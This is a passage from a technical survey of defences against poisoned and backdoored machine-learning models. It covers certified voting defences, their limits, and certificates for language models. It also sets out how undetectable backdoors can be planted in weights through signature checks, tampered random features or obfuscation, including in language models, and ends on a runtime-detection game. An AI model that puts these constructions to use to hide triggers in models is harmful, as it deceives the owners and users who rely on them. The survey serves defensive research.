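Both conditions become harder to satisfy. SPECTRE's covariance guarantee also fails, because the total number of examples it requires grows like $1/\eta^2$, and so like $N^2$ when the number of poisoned examples is fixed. These are sufficient conditions, so a filter may still work when they fail, but the theory no longer gives a reason to expect it.

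Some results for attackers also become weaker. Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the error for triggered inputs divides by $\eta$, so when the number of poisoned examples is fixed, it guarantees a successful attack only if the model's other errors shrink faster than $1/N$. Their bound on clean error becomes easier to satisfy, as do the limits of 1/6 and 1/3 on the poison share in Manoj and Blum's results on filtering. Certificates stated in numbers of examples mean the same thing whatever the size of the dataset.

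If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a defender may not have to find them all. A filter that removed 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, the number at which Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack failed. If the filter also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean documents in a collection of a billion, it would delete a million of them along with the 150 poisoned ones. Losing 0.1% of the data would do the defender very little harm, but nobody is likely to read a million documents to find out whether there was an attack.

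## Limiting the influence of poisoned examples without finding them

A defender can also leave the poisoned examples in the training set and limit each one's effect on the predictions. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the data into $k$ parts, train a separate model on each, and have the models vote. Each inserted example affects only one model, so an attacker who inserts ten examples can corrupt at most ten votes. If the winning class leads by enough, it wins even if all ten are corrupted. The defender doesn't need to identify the poisoned examples or assume that they look different from clean ones.

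### Partition and vote

The method, called DPA for short, has four steps:

1. Compute a fixed number from each training example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Its remainder after division by $k$ decides which part the example goes to.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Run all $k$ models on the input and count the votes $n_c$ for each class $c$.
4. Return the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

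The rule that assigns each example to a part must depend only on that example. If the defender instead cut the dataset into consecutive blocks, one inserted example would shift all the later ones and could change many blocks. Training must also be deterministic, since otherwise a model could change its vote for reasons unrelated to the poison. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

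Adding or removing one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to its closest rival, which reduces the lead by two. The prediction therefore can't change as long as the number of additions and removals is at most

$$\bar\rho(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

The term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival $c'$ would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. This number is the certificate for the input $x$.

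Suppose 50 models classify a photograph of a stop sign. Thirty vote "stop", 14 vote "speed limit" and 6 vote "yield". If "speed limit" has a lower class number than "stop", the certificate is $\lfloor(30-15)/2\rfloor=7$. If seven votes switch from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" still leads 23 to 21, but an eighth switch makes it 22 to 22, and "speed limit" wins the tie. If "stop" had the lower number, it would win that tie and the certificate would be 8.

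Changing an existing example counts as one removal and one insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part. A certificate of 7 therefore covers only three changed examples, and a certificate of 8 covers four. Adding a marked copy, as Gu and colleagues did, counts as only one insertion.

### What the guarantee costs

A certificate can't exceed $k/2$, so a strong guarantee needs many parts, which leaves each model with less data to learn from. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. Certified accuracy at a given number of changes is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certificate at least that large. The last column gives the number of additions and removals at which certified accuracy is 50%.

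| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

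The method works well on MNIST. With the training set split into 3,000 parts, each model trained on about 20 digits and was right only half the time, but their combined vote was right 93.4% of the time. The median certificate was 509 examples, or 0.85% of the training set.

Learning to classify photographs is harder with so few examples. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both the certificate and the accuracy, because weaker models disagree more and the winning class leads by fewer votes. A certificate of nine images covers only 0.018% of the training set, and even a unanimous vote of 50 models gives a certificate of no more than 25. The attacks that Tran and colleagues filtered out used 250 or 500 images, and their networks were over 92% accurate on clean data. The owner of a CIFAR-10 classifier would therefore lose more than 20 points of accuracy for a guarantee that doesn't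 cover those attacks.

This drawback is much smaller if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from all the training images without using their labels, and each model needs only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached a median certificate of 392 changed labels and clean accuracy of 89.0%. This version does not cover attackers who put a trigger into the training images.

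The certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one poisoned example is enough to flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many label changes each model can withstand, then finds the fewest changes that could overturn the vote. On CIFAR-10, its median certificate with 10 parts was up to 26.5% larger than the ordinary certificate with 1,000 parts. However, the result covers only label changes, and the exact calculation applies to networks so wide that they behave like a simpler kind of model.

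### Bagging

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, and one example can end up in several samples. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) derives a certificate for bagging from the fact that small samples usually contain no poisoned examples.

Let each sample contain $b$ of the $n$ training examples, and suppose the attacker changes $r$ of the $n$. A sample avoids all the changed examples with probability $(1-r/n)^b$. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that a model trained on a random clean sample votes for the winner and for the runner-up. Even if every model whose sample contains poison switches from the winner to the runner-up, the winner stays ahead if

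$$p_1-p_2>2\left(1-\left(1-\frac rn\right)^{b}\right).$$

With 100 changed examples among the 60,000 in MNIST and $b=100$, about 15% of samples contain at least one of them, so the winning class needs a lead of 31 percentage points. Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% in this setting. A changed example counts once here, whereas it counts twice in DPA.

Computing the exact probabilities would require training a model on every possible sample. Jia and colleagues estimate them from 1,000 models, so their certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. They also prove that no tighter bound is possible without assumptions about the learning algorithm. Levine and Feizi provide certificates that are certain to hold, and they report larger median certificates on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

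Both methods certify each test input separately, as if the attacker could poison the dataset differently for each one, when a real attacker has to use one dataset for all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022, a different group from the two other Chen teams) therefore calculate how many predictions a single poisoned dataset can change, in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*. They also replace the random samples with ones chosen by a hash function, which limits how many samples each poisoned example can appear in.

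### The best that any learner can do

Since splitting the data costs so much accuracy, it is natural to ask whether a cleverer learner could avoid the cost. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study this as a game with two labels:

1. Chance supplies $n$ training examples and one test example from the same distribution. In the realizable case, some function in the learner's class labels this distribution without error.
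2. The attacker sees all of these examples, including the test example, and replaces up to $\eta n$ of the training examples.
3. The learner trains on the result without knowing the test input.
4. The attacker wins if the learner's function gives the test input the wrong label.

This attacker can tailor the poison to a single known input, whereas a backdoor attacker usually has to poison the data before knowing which inputs will carry the trigger. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the learner can still keep its error at or below a constant times $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, and that in general no learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

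A majority vote achieves this error. The learner splits the data into about $7\eta n$ parts, each with at least $1/(7\eta)$ examples, and trains a model on each part. A known algorithm has an expected error of at most $d/(m+1)$ when trained on $m$ clean examples, so without poison each model would have an expected error of at most $7\eta d$. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average, the probability that at least a sixth of these models would mislabel the test input is at most $6\times 7\eta d=42\eta d$. Otherwise, fewer than a sixth would be wrong without poison, and the attacker can corrupt at most another sixth because each replaced example affects only one part. Fewer than a third of the models are then wrong, so the majority vote is correct.

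For thresholds on a line, where $d=1$, this limits the error to 4.2% when the poison share $\eta$ is 0.1%. For a class with VC dimension 24, the bound exceeds 100% at the same poison share. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best constant.

The lower bound comes from rare inputs. Suppose the class can label $d$ points in every possible way, and all but one of them are rare, with probability $\eta/2$ each. A rare point appears about $\eta n/2$ times in the training data, so at least half the time the attacker can relabel every appearance. The learner then has no evidence about that point's label and has to guess. Khaddaj and colleagues criticised certificates because they fail for features that occur in only a few examples. In this game, no other method can protect such features either. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a more general limit. If the conjecture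 is true, DPA is optimal up to a constant factor, provided its models use the most data-efficient learner.

#### When no function fits the data

In the agnostic case, even the best function in the class makes mistakes, and the attacker can exploit this uncertainty. Suppose all the training examples have the same input, and a fair coin decides each label. Without an attacker, any learner is wrong half the time. Suppose the learner predicts the majority label among 10,000 examples. The number of heads is nearly always within 150 of 5,000. An attacker who knows the test label can therefore make the majority wrong more than 99% of the time by changing at most 150 examples, an $\eta$ of 1.5%.

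Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has this weakness for some coin. As the coin's bias goes from one extreme to the other, the learner's probability of predicting heads goes from 0 to 1, so for some bias it must be one half. With that coin, the attacker can nearly always change the prediction by altering on the order of $\sqrt n$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. Voting still limits the error to a constant times the best function's error, plus a term of order $d\eta$, but no deterministic learner can bring that constant below 2.

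In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem with a learner that picks its function at random, strongly favouring functions with few training errors. A few poisoned examples then change the probabilities only slightly. The learner's error exceeds the best function's by at most about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, and they prove that no learner can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. This guarantee is much weaker than the one of about $d\eta$ in the realizable case. With $d=1$ and $\eta$ = 1%, $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 10% while $d\eta$ is 1%, before constants.

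### What a certificate promises for a triggered input

The bounds of Hanneke and colleagues concern the average error on ordinary inputs, so they don't apply to photographs with an attacker's sticker on them. The certificates hold for any input, including these photographs. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger, because the certificate is computed from the models' votes on the marked photograph itself.

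The guarantee can be calculated from models trained on poisoned data because the number of changes between two datasets is the same in either direction. If the poisoned dataset is seven changes away from the clean one, a certificate of 7 means that training on the clean data would have given the same answer for the same marked photograph.

That answer may still be wrong. Tao and colleagues found triggers that worked on every clean model they tested, and a vote among clean models could have the same weakness. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts backdoors as covered assuming that the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data. A certificate for a photograph without the trigger doesn't cover the same photograph with it, because the models may vote differently. The certified accuracies above come from ordinary test images,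 so they don't show how often a triggered input would get a useful certificate.

A large certificate is also not evidence that the data are clean. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned images, five to each of 50 parts, and all 50 models learn the trigger, they vote unanimously for the attacker's target class, with a certificate of 24 or 25. The certificate is correct, since no 24 changes to the training set could alter the result. But the clean dataset is 250 changes away, so the certificate provides no information about what training on it would have produced. The owner needs an independent reason to believe that the attacker supplied at most 24 images.

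Smaller amounts of poison can lower the certificate without changing the answer. In the stop-sign example, five poisoned examples could reduce the vote from 30–14 to 25–19. The answer is still "stop", but the certificate falls from 7 to 2, so an owner who suspects five poisoned examples can no longer prove that they did not change the answer.

### Certificates for language models

Text is harder to certify than a single label, because changing one word can change all the words after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token and continue from the winning one. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it. They also define a weaker guarantee, called validity, which allows the wording to change but rules out particular harmful outputs.

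In their largest experiment, they divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on each part. The median validity certificate was 249, so an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system produce a different valid tool call. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, so a guarantee of this size could matter in practice, although the model and the task were different. The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, up from 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Training only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the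 median certificate to 163.

Guarantees for free text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and used them to tune three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Against nine poisoned examples, ordinary voting guaranteed the first token for 46% of prompts with OLMo-1B and 10% with Gemma2-2B. Adding a run-off election raised these figures to 62% and 42%. Even with the run-off, the guaranteed text averaged less than one token for both models. The validity guarantees ruled out a particular harmful continuation for 8 to 9 tokens on average.

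Voting can help even where no certificate applies. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published attack, the attack succeeded less often against the 20-model vote than against a single model in all 24 comparisons. The highest success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. Real attacks are evidently weaker than the proof assumes, but an attacker who knew about the vote might do better.

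*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes a different approach, bounding the effect of poison on training itself, and suggests combining it with voting. But according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, one such method gives bounds so loose that they become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

None of these results covers pretraining. To guarantee an answer against 250 added documents, the defender would need at least 500 models, even if every model gave the same answer. The largest model Souly and colleagues trained used 260 billion tokens, and splitting that data among 500 models would give each one 520 million. By the rule they followed, about 20 tokens per parameter, even a model with 600 million parameters needs about 12 billion tokens.

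Ghitu and Wicker avoid this problem by starting every model from the same pretrained network, as Jia and colleagues did in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments. If that network already has a backdoor, all the models may inherit it and vote the same way. The certificate limits only what an attacker can do through the fine-tuning examples, so it doesn't protect against someone who edits the network's weights. Theorists have used voting in a different way against that attacker.

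## Backdoors inserted without poisoned data

A bank that downloads a trained network, or pays a supplier to train one, may never see the training data. Anyone who can edit the network's weights can insert a backdoor without changing any training examples. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier theory usually refers to a particular training dataset and so focuses on poisoning. Their definition lets the attacker change the model in any way.

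Suppose two suppliers deliver networks with identical weights. One trained its network on poisoned data, while the other trained on clean data and then overwrote the weights to match the first's. Both networks respond to the same trigger and can do the same harm, but only the first would count as backdoored under a definition based on the training data.

When the attacker poisons a training set, theorists can conveniently limit the attack by bounding the poison share $\eta$. A definition that drops the training set needs a different limit, because an unlimited attacker could replace the whole model. Christiano and colleagues limit the disagreement rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that the original and backdoored functions differ on a random input.

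### Why guarantees about training data don't carry over

If the attacker edited the weights after training, every training example is clean, so filters such as spectral signatures and SPECTRE can delete only clean ones. Retraining on the rest would remove the backdoor, but only because the owner would be discarding the supplier's network and training a new one. Khaddaj and colleagues' search for the strongest feature also fails, because the models it trains can't learn a trigger that the data don't contain.

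Certificates against data poisoning guarantee that a prediction will stay the same if no more than a given number of training examples are altered, so they don't cover attacks that edit the model directly. Without altering the training data, an attacker could edit every model in Levine and Feizi's voting ensemble to give the same wrong answer, and the unanimous vote would produce the largest possible certificate. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to models trained by the prescribed method.

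Manoj and Blum's results on memorization capacity assume that the learner fits its data honestly and returns a function from an agreed class. Part of their negative result needs only the second assumption. A class with zero capacity contains no backdoored function that is always right on ordinary inputs, so an attacker confined to the class can't install one. But an attacker who edits the model can leave the class. For example, a supplier asked for a threshold function could deliver a program that applies the threshold everywhere except at one secret number.

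The statistical bounds are uninformative for such backdoors. Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the error for triggered inputs is infinite when $\eta$ is zero, even if the edited model responds perfectly to its trigger.

### Editing the weights directly

Researchers have planted backdoors by changing the weights of trained models. Christiano and colleagues trace the approach to Dumford and Scheirer (2020), who still used data to search for the new weights. Hong and colleagues (2022) later introduced more manual methods, which they call handcrafted backdoors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a related attack on face recognition. By changing only the last layer of a trained network, the attacker can stop it recognising a chosen person, or make it confuse two chosen people, with almost no effect on overall accuracy.

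Hong and colleagues claim that their backdoors leave no artefacts in the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, object that this claim rests on the backdoors evading existing defences, so a better defence could overturn it. They think some of the handcrafted backdoors may well be undetectable, but showing this would require a definition of "undetectable" and a proof, both of which they take from cryptography.

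### What "undetectable" means

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. An honest company runs an agreed training procedure and returns a classifier $h$. A dishonest one runs a different procedure, which returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. With the key, the company can change any application slightly so that it gets the opposite decision, and can sell this service to applicants.

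The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the dishonest company's classifiers from the honest company's. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter $n$, which is roughly the length of the key. Let $A$ be an algorithm that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The requirement is

$$\Big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\Big|\le \operatorname{negl}(n),$$

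where $\operatorname{negl}(n)$ eventually falls below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$. In the black-box version, $A$ can only submit inputs and read the answers. In the white-box version, it also receives the full description of the model, including every weight. The two terms describe the defender's access, since the attacker controls the training in both cases.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing many altered applications doesn't help someone who lacks the key make a new one.

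### A signature check added to any model

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even given many signed messages. Goldwasser and colleagues use such a scheme to backdoor any classifier. The backdoored model's trigger rule is to check whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise the original model's answer.

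The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so finding an input where they differ would mean forging a signature. If a random input passes the signature check with probability $2^{-128}$, a billion billion random tests will trigger the backdoor with probability about $3\times10^{-21}$. The security of the signature scheme also rules out more sophisticated searches, provided they are efficient.

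The theorem holds for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography relies on their existence. The backdoor is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. It leaves clean accuracy essentially unchanged because ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature.

An owner who can read the model's code may notice the check, so the theorem does not guarantee white-box undetectability. But noticing the check doesn't help the owner find an input that triggers it, because the code contains only the public key.

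Further training may not help either. Training examples don't set off the check, so in most natural versions they don't cause the training algorithm to change it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for any neural network there is another of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual method of training. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a network would see no change, which ought to raise suspicion.

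### Tampering only with the random numbers

For a backdoor that survives inspection of the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a particular learning method, random Fourier features. It produces a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian distribution and the numbers $b_i$ uniformly from between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts only the output weights $w_i$.

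The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm but draws the $g_i$ from another distribution, which looks Gaussian but contains a regularity that can be detected only with the key. The key is a fixed vector. Adding it to an input reverses the network's answer, unless the input was too close to the boundary between the two labels.

The proof of undetectability works by contradiction. Everything after the random draw is ordinary training, which anyone can do. If an efficient algorithm could tell backdoored networks from clean ones, someone could train a network on random vectors of unknown origin and use the algorithm to find out which distribution they came from. That would mean solving a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that finding short vectors in an arbitrary lattice is infeasible even for quantum computers,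 and they base new encryption standards on this belief.

The proof covers every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Goldwasser and colleagues name spectral signatures and SPECTRE as methods that must fail here unless they solve the lattice problem. The paper also gives a similar construction for networks of ReLU units, based on the difficulty of finding a direction of unusually high variance that involves only a few coordinates.

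This result means that a bank could require a cryptographic proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored network. To prevent this, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself, demand proof that the company drew them properly, or have several parties generate them together. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest all three, but warn that proving honest training takes the company much more work than the training itself. The remedy is also unsuited to a bank that is buying expertise as well as computing power, because that bank has no prescribed algorithm to check the training against.

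### Objections to the white-box result

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, while most networks in use have many layers and train all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the known random distribution gives the proof a natural description of a clean model, which ordinary trained networks lack. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether the white-box backdoors would survive further training.

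The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Bogdanov and colleagues raise a more damaging objection, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. They say an efficient attacker without the key can find adversarial examples for the lattice-based network that are stronger than the backdoor's. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that the key gives its holder extra power, because the backdoor needs a much smaller change to the input than natural adversarial examples typically do. If the objection holds, the backdoor is undetectable but adds little to what an outsider with the weights can already do, though the key still saves its holder the work of searching.

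The guarantee is also asymptotic. It allows triggers that change only $d^{1/c}$ of the $d$ input coordinates, for any constant $c$, but the lattice problem protecting the backdoor then has only $d^{1/c}$ dimensions. With 10,000 coordinates and $c=4$, that is ten dimensions, far too few for the problem to be hard.

### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues remove the restriction to special learners in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program without changing the function it computes. If either of two equivalent programs of equal size is obfuscated, no efficient observer can tell which one it was. In their setting, an honest supplier trains a network by any method and obfuscates it before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or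 private training data. They prove that a dishonest supplier in this setting can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

The proof assumes that the honest supplier also obfuscates its networks. If honest networks were ordinary lists of trained weights, an obfuscated one would stand out. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore consider these honest models contrived, and add that the obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that their constructions are purely theoretical, and leave open whether less demanding cryptography would be enough. They also extend the result to language models, assuming a suitable way to hide a message inside ordinary text.

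Draguns and colleagues (2024) used cryptographic functions to build backdoors into the weights of language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient attacker can elicit the backdoored behaviour, even with full access to the weights, but the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. An inspector might therefore notice that something is wrong with the model without being able to find out what the backdoor does.

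More recent work has moved towards ordinary image classifiers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tests the signature backdoor on them and finds that it works, though checking signatures adds a lot of computation and the defender must not see the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* aims for white-box undetectability in pretrained networks with many layers, using the same kind of sparse, high-variance direction as the ReLU construction. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* places the backdoor in a network's internal representations. Bogdanov and colleagues report that it withstood several defences in experiments, which is weaker evidence than a proof against all efficient tests.

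#### A backdoor that unlimited computing power barely detects

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks that doesn't limit the detector's computing power. It has three conditions:

- The first layer compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$ using random Gaussian weights, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like pixel values.

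The dishonest trainer again changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the distance is about 0.1, so even a detector with unlimited computing power classifies a network correctly at most about 55% of the time.

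An advantage of that size is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can achieve roughly this much. Their guarantee covers more powerful detectors than Goldwasser and colleagues' does, but allows those detectors a larger advantage.

The backdoor also lets the trainer alter any input substantially while hardly changing the network's output. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network's outputs for an ankle boot and its altered copy were closer together than its outputs for two ordinary ankle boots. An attacker could use such a collision to create a false match, but not to get a rejected loan application approved by changing it slightly.

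Bogdanov and colleagues also measure the key holder's advantage as the ratio of the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve to the largest gap that the key holder ever gets. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this ratio grows roughly like $2^{n/m}$. The key therefore gives its holder a power that outsiders lack, whereas the lattice-based backdoor apparently gave no such power.

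### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. The simplest method is to train a new model on trusted data, but an owner able to do that might not have needed a supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues propose randomized smoothing, which runs the model on several noisy copies of the input and averages the answers, so that small changes to the input have little effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the trigger, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. More noise also makes the model less accurate.

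*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, points to another weakness. An attacker targeting a particular input can corrupt the model's answers throughout the region around it, so all the noisy copies get the wrong answer too. This region can be small enough not to noticeably affect overall accuracy.

Their alternative is to query the model on random inputs from across the input space and work out the answer they want from its outputs. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition modulo a fixed number gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, choose a random $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it again to add the two results. Each of the three calls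 fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with many values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without revealing which inputs the program gets wrong.

#### What counts as removal

Many different models can have the same high accuracy, and an attacker can choose one that contains a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore require the cleaned model to be essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied, so that the attacker can't choose what mistakes it may still make.

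The defender has to check that the supplied model is accurate, which takes only a modest number of labelled examples. For security, the method assumes that the true labels follow a sufficiently simple rule. It must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could ignore the suspect one.

#### Cleaning a whole model

The first class of rules applies to inputs made of $n$ values, each 1 or −1, with every combination equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the values. The function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has absolute value at least $\tau$. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the values belong to this class.

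The defender uses queries to find the parities with large weights in the suspect model, then re-estimates their weights from trusted examples. The attacker can't influence the list of parities if the suspect model and some Fourier-heavy function each fit the true labels with mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$. The model and that function then differ by at most $\tau/3$ in root mean square, so no weight differs by more than $\tau/3$. In the suspect model, a parity that belongs on the list therefore has a weight of at least $2\tau/3$ and any other has at most $\tau/3$, so the defender can tell them apart.

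For decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of input variables, this takes polynomial time, while the standard method of learning them from random examples takes longer. But the suspect model must be very accurate. With 128 variables and a tree of depth 7, $\tau$ is 1/64, and the two-label version of the theorem allows an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$, which is fewer than two errors per million inputs.

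#### Cleaning one prediction at a time

The other results concern labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function of $n$ real numbers, with inputs spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The defender wants a safe prediction for one input $x^*$, which the attacker may have chosen.

In the linear case, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, chosen so that each point on its own is evenly distributed over the region. The suspect model is accurate for most points chosen this way. The defender draws a line through the model's two answers, reads off the value at $x^*$, repeats this with new points and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, and the method needs no new labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch needs a number of examples proportional to $n$.

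The random points usually lie far from $x^*$, so small errors in the model's answers grow when the defender extends the line. For the defender to guarantee a prediction within $\delta$, the suspect model's answers must nearly always be within $\delta/(20n)$ of the true labels. With $n = 1{,}000$ inputs, the answers must be 20,000 times more precise than the prediction. The attacker can still choose the prediction within the final margin of $\delta$.

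If the noise in the true labels is harmless, an improved version uses trusted examples to remove any systematic bias the attacker introduced. It also reduces the growth in error from a factor of about $n$ to about $n^{0.9}$, which is only a twofold improvement for 1,000 inputs, before constants. For polynomials of degree $d$, the error grows by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$, so even quadratic functions of many inputs need an extremely precise model.

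#### Where the method can't help

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that some assumption about the data is necessary. They use Feldman's (2009) result that, if a learner must succeed for every distribution of inputs, choosing which inputs to have labelled gives almost no advantage over receiving random labelled examples. Even a model that labelled every input correctly would then be of little use to the defender, so cleaning a backdoored model couldn't take much less work than learning from scratch.

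Unstructured labels cause the same difficulty. If a separate coin toss decides each input's label, the model's answers on other inputs contain no information about the label of the input the defender cares about. The labels of photographs fall somewhere between coin tosses and a linear function, and the pixels are far from evenly distributed, so none of these theorems applies to an image classifier. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real models.

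## A definition of backdoors that mentions no training set

An owner who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to check each input as it arrives. Christiano and colleagues built their definition of a backdoor around this task, called runtime detection. They chose it because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that judging a whole model can be infeasible when the defender has no particular input to examine. A runtime detector does have the input that may trigger the backdoor. Runtime detection also suits cases where the attacker has one chance to change the model and the owner can act afterwards.

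### The attacker-defender game

In a 2025 paper at the theory conference ITCS, Christiano and colleagues define a backdoor using a game. Inputs are strings of $n$ bits, and every function in an agreed class $\mathcal{F}$ labels each input 0 or 1. For example, the original function might be a bank's honest model for approving loans, and someone might bribe the supplier to change the decision for one applicant.

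1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$, also in $\mathcal{F}$, with

$$f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

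4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input $x$, or $f^*$ with the trigger $x^*$.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins if it accepts the honest pair, if it rejects the backdoored pair, or if the attacker's $f^*$ breaks the conditions in step 3. It has white-box access to the function it received but never sees the other one. It can draw as many random inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ as it likes and label them with the function it received. The class $\mathcal{F}$ is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some defender wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

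The attacker can produce $f^*$ by any method, as long as $f^*$ belongs to the class. The trigger here is one complete input, such as a single applicant's file, whereas in most experiments it is a mark that works on many inputs.

### Why chance has to draw the trigger

The order of the first three steps is essential. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of functions that each label one input 1 and all others 0. The class has VC dimension 1, so it ought to be easy to defend. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be uniform.

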